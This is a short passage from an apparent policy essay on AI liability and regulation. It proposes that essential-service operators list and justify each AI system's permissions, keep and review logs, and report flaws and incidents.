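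If AI companies had to pay for more of the damage they cause, they would have a reason to find the cheapest effective protection, including measures the Code omits. But compensation comes only after the harm, and a claimant would have to show what went wrong inside a system the defendant controls. Liability would therefore work better if companies also had a duty to keep usable logs.

The government should probably begin with essential services and a few requirements that an inspector can check. It could require a hospital or power company to list what each AI system is allowed to do, justify each permission, keep logs and review them at set intervals. It could also require the system's developer to publish a way to report flaws and to warn known customers about serious ones. Most of these duties are already in the Code as requirements or recommendations, and they would make it harder for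 an organisation to miss incidents and so avoid reporting them. Ministers could then use the incident reports to decide which other provisions justify their cost.
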